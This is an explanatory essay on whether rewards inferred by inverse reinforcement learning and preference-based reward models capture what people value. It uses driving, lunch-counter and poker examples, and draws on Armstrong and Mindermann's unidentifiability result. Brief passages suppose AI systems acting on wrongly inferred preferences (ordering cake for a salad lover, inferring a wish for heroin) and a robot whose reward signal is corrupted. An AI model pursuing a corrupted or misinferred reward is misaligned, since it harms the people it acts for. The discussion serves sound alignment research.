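# Can Behavior Show That an Inferred Reward Captures What People Value?

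## What is an inferred reward, and what counts as validating it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, and searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rudolf Kálmán posed the problem for control systems in 1964, economists have estimated models of much the same form since the 1980s, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000. Engineers now use IRL for robots, self-driving cars and route planning, and a closely related method produces the reward models used to train chatbots.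 Researchers mostly check an inferred reward by testing how well it predicts further behavior. It is much less clear whether such a test can show that the reward reflects what a person values, because habit, bias and false belief also shape behavior.

Suppose a woman can drive to work by the highway or by a river road that takes six minutes longer. Over twenty working days, she takes the river road fifteen times. An analyst who fits a reward function to these trips might claim that it predicts what she does, or that it is what she values. Next month's trips can test the first claim directly, but they can test the second only in combination with other evidence or assumptions. The same twenty trips could occur because she loves the river, or because she wrongly believes that roadworks still close a lane of the highway and merely puts up with the river road.

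### From choices to a reward

A state is the situation a person is in, such as being at the junction at eight in the morning, and an action is something she can do there. Her policy is the rule that determines what she does in each state. It may involve chance, such as taking the river road with probability 0.75. The reward function gives higher numbers to what she supposedly wants more. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into the policy. The analyst sees only a sample of the choices she makes under this policy.

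Most actions matter because of what they lead to, so the models assign each action a value equal to its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later, usually discounted for delay. This technical definition of "value" does not tie it to what a person values in the everyday sense.

To get from values to choices, IRL usually assumes the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so that

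P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, as *Human irrationality* (2021) puts it in a comparison of planner models, choices are uniformly random, and as β grows without limit they approach perfect optimization.

To fit a reward, the analyst guesses a reward function, often a weighted sum of features such as minutes, tolls and road surface, and computes the value of every action under that guess. Softmax turns these values into predicted probabilities. The analyst then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices more probable, and repeats the process until that probability stops rising. In maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used version, Rawat and Rust show that each adjustment is the gap between the feature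 totals in the recorded trips and the model's expected totals. The gap is zero when fitting ends, so the model will match the fitted trips on those totals, and only new behavior can count as a check.

With two options, the rule reduces to P(river) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δ)), where Δ is the value of the river road minus that of the highway. The driver took the river road on fifteen of twenty trips, so the odds are three to one and β·Δ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The river road is therefore worth 1.10 more than the highway if β is 1 and 0.55 more if β is 2, and both values of β give exactly the same predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states more generally that β is not identifiable, meaning that data and assumptions do not fix it uniquely, unless the analyst already knows some reward to calibrate against.

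Suppose the analyst infers from her other trips, with β held at 1, that each extra minute lowers a route's reward by 0.1. Six extra minutes then lower it by 0.6, so something about the river road must add 1.70 to leave a net 1.10. The analyst would report that she values that something at seventeen minutes of her time. If she is actually avoiding roadworks that don't exist, the seventeen minutes are an artifact, but the model fits her choices just as well.

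Economists generally read choices like the five days on the highway as sensible responses to things the analyst cannot see, such as an early meeting. Bayesian IRL, an early probabilistic version, treats them as errors. Both readings use the same formula, and neither covers a lapse that always runs in one direction. A false belief about roadworks, for example, pushes the driver toward the same route every morning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods hold β fixed and so treat every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

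Softmax also works poorly when options resemble each other. It makes the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available. If the county opens a second river road just like the first, each river road must remain three times as likely as the highway, so the highway's share drops from 25 to 14 percent even though nothing about the highway or the driver has changed. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that softmax is the only rule that satisfies this independence assumption and several others, and he grants that the assumption fails for redundant actions. He offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, which gives no reason to think that drivers choose that way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that softmax is practical but argues that inferring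 people's preferences and values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality.

Reward models trained on human comparisons rest on the same idea. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function, assuming that the chance of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward and that raters err at a constant rate. For chatbots, people compare written answers instead of clips. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later behavior, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute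 utility.

### The usual checks

Researchers have a handful of ways to test an inferred reward, and each sets it against something different.

- Prediction of held-out choices compares what the inferred reward and its planner imply with choices that the analyst kept out of the fitting.
- Prediction in changed conditions compares a forecast for a new situation, such as a closed road, with what people do once it arrives.
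- Recovery of known parameters compares the inferred reward with the one a researcher wrote into a simulated agent.
- Stability compares rewards inferred from different sessions, or from different people, with one another.
- Expert review compares the inferred reward, or the behavior it recommends, with the judgment of someone who knows the domain.
- Endorsement compares the result with people's own answers when someone asks whether it describes what they want.

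Held-out prediction takes the least work of these checks, and it can be very easy to pass. Rawat and Rust give an example in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β at 1, this reward reproduces her behavior perfectly. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the model's summary value for every state is log 1 = 0. Future states therefore have no effect on the predicted choice, and softmax returns the original probabilities. Suppose the driver takes the river road because it leads past a bakery. The log-probability reward is attached to the road itself. If the bakery closes, a reward for getting bread would predict a switch to the highway, but the log-probability reward predicts no change.

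That is the argument for testing in changed conditions. If bridge repairs add ten minutes to the river road, the inferred reward puts the road's net advantage at 1.70 − 1.60 = 0.10, which predicts that the driver will take it about 52 percent of the time. If she drives by habit, she will probably keep taking it three days in four, and the prediction will fail. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in economics that passed this kind of test, in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Passing rules out the log-probability trick but not a stable false belief, which the driver would still hold in the new conditions.

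Recovery tests allow a more exact score because the true reward is known. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several measures: the numerical distance between the inferred and true rewards, the share of actions on which the two resulting policies agree, and regret, which is the value lost as measured by the true reward. They prefer regret because two policies that differ in a single state may still differ greatly in what they achieve. *IR$^3$* (2026) runs a recovery test on language models, using five existing reward models as ground truth. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) criticizes earlier IRL work for not validating the reward directly. It trains new agents on the inferred reward and scores them with the environment's own reward. In all these tests, the true reward exists as software. No such software exists for the woman on the river road, and recovering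 rewards from simulated softmax agents shows only that a method works on softmax agents.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues, 2023) reports what it describes as the largest published application of IRL. The team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on a worldwide road network. The trips came from a two-week period, with some dates used for fitting and others for testing. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

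The paper's abstract reports a 16 to 24 percent improvement in "route quality", and Rawat and Rust repeat the phrase. The main measure behind it counts a suggested route as correct only if it exactly matches the one the traveler took. The team also reports how much the two routes overlap and, where applicable, the probability the model gave the real trip. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), Google's announcement of the work, uses the plainer term "route match rate". So route quality here means how well the model predicts held-out choices. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, just under seven percentage points, which the team reports as a relative gain of 15.9 percent. The 24 percent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers. The team had no worldwide data for these, but its results table shows a gain of that size in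 nine test cities. The announcement also mentions live experiments with users but gives no figures for them.

The trips also come from active navigation mode, when the app is giving directions, and the paper does not discuss how many drivers were following them. The baseline matched fewer than half of the trips, but this doesn't show that the other drivers ignored the app, because the baseline used fixed travel-time estimates and the directions drivers saw on the day may have been different. To the extent that drivers followed the app's directions, the match rate measures agreement with an earlier version of Google Maps.

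A reward that fits behavior well can include corrections for errors in the data, as happened with a road in Nottingham. The map data marked the road as private because of a gate across it, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people drove straight through. The fitted model gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which improved the suggested route. Nobody in Nottingham values that stretch of road for itself; the reward cancels the map error, and it is in the reward function because that is where the method could make the correction. The team found cases like this by inspecting the segments with the largest learned rewards, a modest form of expert review, and acknowledged that some of what the model learns will not reflect users' true preferences. This hardly matters for suggesting routes, but it would matter a good deal to someone who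 read the reward function as an account of what drivers care about.

### From fit to value

"What people value" can mean at least three things. It may mean the utility that rationalizes a person's choices, meaning any assignment of numbers to the options that makes her choices the best available or nearly so. In this sense, the driver values the river road. It may mean her reflective preference, which is what she would stand by after informed consideration. If she would take the highway on hearing that the roadworks ended two years ago, her reflective preference is for the highway. Or it may mean her well-being, which is what makes her life go better. The river road might be good for her nerves even though she would give it up on reflection. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which of these matters most and about whether people always have a settled preference. Held-out prediction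 suits the first sense, endorsement is evidence of the second if the person is well informed when she answers, and none of the six checks measures the third directly.

With those senses apart, the step from "it predicts" to "it is what she values" can be written out as an argument.

1. The inferred reward, run through the assumed planner, closely predicts behavior that played no part in fitting it.
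2. The assumed planner is close to the person's real one, so that it errs where she errs and in the same way.
3. Given that planner, no materially different reward would predict her behavior as well.
4. The reward that drives her behavior is what she values, in the sense at issue.
5. Therefore the inferred reward captures what she values.

Predicting held-out behavior tests premise 1. Predicting behavior in changed conditions also partly tests premise 3, because rewards that predict the same behavior in the old conditions can predict different behavior in the new ones.

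Premise 2 is harder to establish, since behavior alone cannot separate a reward from the planner that acts on it. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue that if softmax fails to explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot be used to infer the right reward from their behavior. A good fit is weak evidence that the planner is right. Barnes and colleagues tried three planners in their nine test cities, each with its own fitted reward of the same form. The planners made different assumptions about how far ahead people weigh alternative routes, yet they matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 percent of drives.

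Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "values" means. If it means the utility that rationalizes a person's choices, the premise is close to true by definition. If it means reflective preference or well-being, the premise is a substantive claim about the person, and the driver who imagines roadworks is a counterexample, no matter how many of her trips the analyst predicts.

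## Can behavior separate what people want from how well they pursue it?

Suppose the analyst could follow the driver for the rest of her life, on every road and in all weather, until the model predicted every choice she made. It would still be unclear whether she likes the river road or takes it by mistake, because two people who want different things can behave identically if one pursues her goal well and the other pursues hers badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with anything a person does. IRL also has an older, milder ambiguity that remains even when the analyst knows the planner, though better experiments can partly remove it.

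### Ambiguity with a known planner

Even if the driver always chooses the best available plan by her own reward, several rewards will fit her behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every choice is equally good under that reward. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same constant to each, also doesn't change her decisions.

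In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious case, now known as potential shaping. It assigns every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with zero for the destination, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on each later step. Each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the additions cancel along any route, except for the starting state's number. Without discounting, the analyst could add five points when the driver reaches a bridge and subtract five when she leaves it. Her best route would stay the same, but anyone reading the reward function would think she liked reaching bridges. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can alter the best policy, unless the analyst assumes more about the environment.

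Softmax choosers leave the same freedom. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), data from one environment, however rich, fix a softmax agent's reward only up to shaping. The log-probability reward from the bakery example belongs to this family. With β at 1,

log P(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the model's summary value for each state, so the log-probability reward is the true reward r after shaping with V as the potential.

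Rewards in this family can predict different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose a fitted reward function attaches the five points to the turn toward the bridge, and a closure then diverts that turn onto another street. Under the fitted reward, the driver would gain five points with no later penalty to cancel them, so the model may predict that she makes the turn just to collect them. If she doesn't, the analyst can reject that reward.

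In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) propose a method in which a learner chooses a series of environments and watches an optimal agent act in each. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every observed policy is optimal. If it can set the dynamics freely, a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward except for its scale and zero point. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the observations, however many experiments the learner runs. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that experiments can remove experimental unidentifiability, and the rest representational unidentifiability. They consider the representational kind superficial, since nobody needs to know whether a reward is in dollars or cents.

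Analysts have a harder time inferring a reward when they cannot choose the environments in which they observe the agent. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, propose a criterion for choosing a policy in a new setting when the rewards that fit the demonstrations imply different policies there. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some forecasts for new conditions hold even when the data do not determine the reward. But all these results require the agent to be optimal, or to depart from optimal behavior according to a formula that the analyst knows.

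### Ambiguity with an unknown planner

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that requirement. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p maps any reward function to a policy. To make the analyst's job as easy as possible, they assume that he already knows the person's environment and complete policy π, so observing more behavior would teach him nothing. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

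Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The theorem's other half, that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward, is true by definition. Behavior therefore puts no restriction on the reward and very little on the planner.

Two of the three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate use planners that respond to reward, so the objection one might raise to a planner that ignores its input applies to only one pair.

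- The indifferent planner always returns π. Paired with a reward of zero everywhere, it still returns π.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Let R_π give 1 to whatever π does in each state and 0 to everything else. The highest reward in each state then belongs to the action that π takes, so the greedy planner reproduces π.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under −R_π, the action that π takes gets −1 and everything else gets 0, so the anti-greedy planner also reproduces π.

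Consider a woman who takes cake over salad whenever a lunch counter has both. Here are three explanations, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | Predicted choice | What an AI should order for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Cake | Salad |
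| Salad lover who yields to temptation | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to any sweet thing in front of her, then takes the highest total | Cake | Salad |

The cake lover and the cake hater are the greedy and anti-greedy pairs again. All three explanations predict every lunch correctly, so testing them on more held-out lunches cannot favor one of them. But an AI system acting on the woman's behalf would behave differently under each. It would order the same lunch for the cake hater and the salad lover, but make different choices for them elsewhere. If she always picks an aisle seat on planes, an AI that took her for a salad lover would book the aisle, because her weakness only affects sweet things. An AI that took her for a cake hater, who does everything backwards, would book the window.

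Changing the conditions under which she chooses does not settle whether she buys cake because of temptation. Suppose the counter begins taking orders a day ahead, and she orders salad. Most people would say this shows that the cake had tempted her. But a reward can depend on the state, so a fully rational woman could want cake when she is standing in front of it and want to order salad when she is filling in a form. The reward R_π for her policy across both situations fits perfectly, and so does its negative with the anti-greedy planner. Anyone who rejects these readings as contrived is relying on something besides fit, either a preference for simple explanations or the view that choices made in advance show more of what a person wants.

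An AI system that knows only the policy also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound behind this claim from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a possibly falsified version of their true reward. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for useful work.

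The proof pairs each reward with its reverse. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under a reward R, and the AI's policy earns G, then its regret is M − G. Under the reverse reward −R, the best total is −m and the AI earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret under R, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the R with the largest M − m shows that, whatever policy the AI follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible under any reward.

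The lunch example meets this bound exactly. If the AI orders cake with probability q, its regret is 1 − q if she is the cake lover and q if she is the cake hater. Flipping a coin minimizes its worst-case regret, giving a regret of one half in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction, which is a stronger claim than the bound they state. The bound also concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't account for how likely she is to be the cake hater, which few people would believe.

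### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual formal way to try to dismiss the cake hater hypothesis is to apply Occam's razor, which gives simpler explanations a higher probability before any data arrive. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

They first show that none of the three degenerate pairs can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more symbols than a program for that pair. A few more symbols then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.

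If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, then so is (−p, −R). The planner −p flips the sign of the reward it is given and then applies p, so the two minus signs cancel. A small edit turns a program for one pair into a program for the other, so the two pairs have about the same complexity.

Finally, they argue that any sensible pair, one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to describe a person's biases in detail, not just list them. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also include answers to questions about rationality on which cultures differ, and which one person may answer differently from one day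 to the next.

These steps have less formal support than the first theorem. Complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages. A language could, for instance, use the single symbol 0 for the sensible pair and make every other pair extremely long. They exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the edits described above add at most some constant c to the complexity. They rely on intuition for the size of c. They also do not define a sensible pair, and say that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. They call the third step a conjecture. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer objected that an earlier draft put no upper limit on the constant and did not justify the claim about sensible pairs. The reviewer later found the reply on sensible pairs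 convincing, but still saw little new in the no-free-lunch result because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it.

The list of biases does not establish the third step. It shows that a sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the behavior. That program must also reproduce every anchoring effect, for chocolate and for wine. If brains produce behavior by something like wanting and planning, the shortest program might contain the sensible pair.

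Even then, the opposite reward would take only a few more symbols to write. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so if the minus signs added ten bits, the sensible pair would start out about a thousand times likelier than its opposite. But each pair is the other with its signs flipped, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one should be written without minus signs. A language built around penalties instead of rewards might make the other pair shorter. An analyst who picks the language that gives the sensible answer has assumed that answer.

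Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalizing running time as well as length, but this doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that acts like the indifferent planner in half of the states and like the greedy one in the other half.

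Physics also has rival theories that no data can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, imagines invisible angels that push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. A physicist could use the angel theory without harm, because it makes the same predictions. But two accounts of someone's preferences that predict behavior equally well might lead an AI system to take opposite actions. The post adds that the simplest account of human behavior is that people are always fully rational, which would imply that the woman loves cake and that every purchase people regret gave them what they wanted.

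### What counts as a mistake

Christiano, who also worked on the clip comparisons described earlier, reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this problem still wide open, and every practical version is harder because real analysts have limited data.

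*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which studies models that draw on a person's own archive, compares two possible worlds that produce the same archive but in which the person prefers different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive behaves the same way in both worlds, so its chances of naming the right action in each add up to at most one. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help. The result assumes that the archives match exactly, and it leaves open whether another kind of evidence could separate the two worlds.

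Christiano is mainly concerned with AI systems that should do better than the people they learned from. Researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the woman at the lunch counter would take cake forever, and one of the driver would keep avoiding roadworks that ended long ago. To improve on a person, the system needs an error model, an account of which parts of her behavior are errors, so that it can discard those and keep the rest. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers cannot choose an error model by its predictive accuracy, since models that divide the same behavior differently into aims and errors may predict it equally well.

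The discussion under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two inferences about the same man. He drinks coffee every morning, and an AI system infers that he would rather not but can't wake up without it. He has never taken heroin, but after trying it he would act as if he wanted it, so another system might infer that he wants heroin and that his abstinence is the mistake. Both systems predict his behavior correctly. Nearly everyone would accept the first inference as possible and reject the second as monstrous, but the reason for the difference isn't in his behavior so far.

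Christiano grants that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the Google Maps work fits it. He does not expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Where the missing assumption can come from

The analyst has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption," which is an assumption about which behavior counts as a mistake, or about which rewards are likely, that observation alone cannot supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is helpful if one remembers that a normative assumption can still be a good one. Such assumptions can come from several sources, some safer than others.

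People routinely infer each other's goals from behavior. Someone who sees a man trip on a curb does not conclude that he wanted to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann reply to this apparent counterexample that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people reach the same conclusion from behavior that permits many, they must share assumptions that they did not get from the behavior. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests identifying those assumptions and building them into the inference. That might be enough for cases like tripping on a curb.

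People agree less in harder cases, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles where many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even where everybody agrees, that only shows that they share an assumption, which could be wrong.

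Engineers usually make assumptions that restrict the planner. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a constant reward cannot explain all behavior once the analyst assumes a maximum-entropy (softmax) planner. A softmax chooser who cared about nothing would split her lunches evenly between cake and salad, so a steady run of cake rules out a constant reward. This restriction makes the reward much easier to identify, but it requires the analyst to assume in advance that every departure from the best option is random. That assumption is normative despite its technical name, and it implies that a woman who always takes cake must like cake.

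Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data and asked what they would still have to assume. They started with the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This limits how much the planner can vary, but it was not enough by itself, because a person who consistently maximizes a reward behaves just like one who consistently minimizes its negative. They then tried adding two further assumptions, one at a time.

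One assumption was that the person chooses close to optimally, which rules out the cake hater. It also counts against the salad lover, who does worse than she could at every lunch, and in favor of the cake lover, who never errs. An analyst who relies on this assumption will tend to mistake lasting weaknesses for preferences.

The other assumption was that the analyst already knows what the person wants in some tasks. If she is playing chess to win, her games reveal how she plans, and the analyst can use that knowledge to interpret her choice of lunch. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly uses behavior on tasks whose rewards are known or can be labeled. This is the most promising of the restrictions, because the analyst can learn what the person's mistakes look like instead of guessing. It still requires a normative assumption, since whoever labels the tasks has to decide what the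 person wanted. The method also needs her errors to carry over from one task to another, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. In their simulations, learning the planner sometimes beat assuming a wrong one, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was inaccurate, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different restriction, the assumption in most earlier work that a person's policy is fixed. It treats the person as still learning and makes weaker assumptions than noisy optimality. Changes over time may well be informative. If the driver tries the highway one morning and never goes back to the river road, it is reasonable to think she learned something. But an analyst who reads the change as progress assumes that her later choices are the better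 guide, and people also slide into habits they would have rejected at the start.

What the woman says is another source of evidence. She might say that she wishes she ate less cake. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, talking is an action and therefore part of the policy, so the theorem covers it too. A cake lover might say this out of politeness, and a cake hater who always does whatever she likes least might say it because she dislikes saying it. To treat the remark as a report of what she wants, the analyst has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Most listeners would assume this automatically, and it is probably a safer assumption than near-optimality. It is still a normative assumption when what she says conflicts with what she eats, because the analyst needs some basis for deciding which is the mistake.

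Brain data, unlike speech, fall outside the theorem. A policy records what a person does in each situation, but not how she decides to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which only an unlikely four of a kind could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, judge from his manner that he has the better hand, and call so that he can win big. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. They involve different programs, since in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while in the second she estimates them from Bob's behavior and calls if they are bad. Someone who could read Alice's program would therefore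 know which reward she was pursuing.

That works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled. In a comment on one of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function from brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. Part of that function, such as which signals drive which actions, is a matter for neuroscience. The rest is again normative. If a scan of the woman at the lunch counter showed both a craving for cake and a standing intention to eat salad, the analyst would know something that watching her choose lunch could never reveal, but would still have to decide which of the two to call what she wants.

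## How can biases and habits produce a reward that fits well and is wrong?

People's errors are more ordinary than always acting against their own preferences, and psychologists have described some of them precisely enough to model as planners. If an analyst leaves one of these errors out of the model, the model may fit the behavior just as well, because the inferred reward shifts to compensate.

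### Present bias

Suppose the woman at the lunch counter gets a reward of 6 from cake, all of it while she eats, and 10 from salad, which gives her a better afternoon. Suppose also that she has what economists call present bias, and halves any reward that doesn't come at once. At the counter, she compares 6 for the cake with 5 for the salad and takes the cake. The evening before, both rewards lie ahead of her, so she halves both, compares 3 with 5 and plans to have salad.

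An analyst whose model doesn't include this bias sees her take cake every day. He concludes that cake has the higher reward, and he correctly predicts her next lunch every time. But an AI system that used this reward to order for her would leave her 4 points worse off at each lunch.

Some noise in her choices wouldn't reveal the mistake. If she follows the softmax rule with β at 1, the one-point gap at the counter means she takes cake on 73 percent of days. The analyst infers that cake is worth one point more than salad, and his model reproduces the 73 percent exactly. His predictions become wrong only when she starts ordering a day ahead. The model still predicts cake 73 percent of the time, but she orders it 12 percent of the time.

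A commitment choice can also show whether she foresees her own weakness. Suppose that in the evening she can pay the counter to refuse to sell her cake the next day. If she foresees her weakness, a lunch with cake on offer is worth 3 to her that evening, because she knows she will take it, and a lunch without cake on offer is worth 5. She would pay up to 2 points for the restriction. Economists call such a person sophisticated. A naive person has the same bias but expects to choose salad when the time comes, so she would not pay for the restriction. The two women make the same choice at the counter. An advance order exposes the bias in both of them, but an offer of commitment exposes it only in the sophisticated one.

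The woman might reverse an advance order because she knows better at noon what she feels like eating, but that doesn't explain why she would pay to remove an option. If she expected to know better at noon, she would want to keep her choices open. Even so, the analyst needs a normative assumption to side with the evening plan.

### Inferring the bias along with the reward

A model of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit could predict the smoking well and still miss what the smoker values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue for inferring biases and false beliefs together with the reward. It divides a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a steeper discount. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now, but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about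 $3.44 to $3.23.

Their simulated agents walk across a small grid to a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two donut stores. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest path, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. The inference method considers many combinations of rewards, beliefs about which places are open, strength of discounting, amount of noise and type of agent, and weighs each by how probable it makes the observed walk. Alice's walk has two main explanations. Either she chooses very erratically, or she is naive and values the cafe more than donuts, since she headed there, but only a little more, since she stopped on the way.

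The method can therefore infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often. Given two trips to the donut store and one to the cafe, it assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The 0.59 depends on prior assumptions, and it rises as the researchers assign a lower prior probability to very noisy choice. They also had to specify the possible biases and the shape of the discounting curve, and to decide that the undiscounted reward counts as the agent's preference.

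To validate the method, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. Of fifty people who saw the three trips, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points, which is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, people who knew nothing else about the agent mostly explained a walk like Alice's by saying that the agent didn't know about the nearer donut store or liked the farther one, and less often by temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly. This shows that the method's interpretations roughly match those of onlookers. The experiments don't test its predictions or compare its results with anybody's values, since the walkers are fictional. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses.

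### Habit, wanting and liking

Unlike present bias, which still responds to what the options are worth, a habit is a tendency to repeat an action that was rewarded in the past, whatever its result is worth now. Psychologists detect habits with the outcome-devaluation test, which Anthony Dickinson, Christopher Adams and colleagues developed in the early 1980s. They trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after eating that food until the rats refused it. They then returned the rats to the lever and counted the presses. The lever no longer delivered food, so the rats couldn't learn to stop pressing by getting the food they now refused.

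Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made some of them dislike the food. Of these, the rats with moderate training pressed less, which indicates that they had been working for the food. Rats with several times as much training kept pressing about as often as rats that still liked the food. Before the change, an observer would have seen both groups press the lever and eat, and could have explained either group's behavior by a reward for food.

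The test works because the experimenters can separately check what the food is worth to the rat by offering it and seeing whether the rat eats it. An analyst without that information could fit the overtrained rats' behavior well by assigning a reward to lever pressing itself. The model would correctly predict that these rats keep pressing after the devaluation, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that they value pressing for its own sake. Predicting behavior in changed conditions helps test an inferred reward only if the analyst also knows how the change affected what the agent wants.

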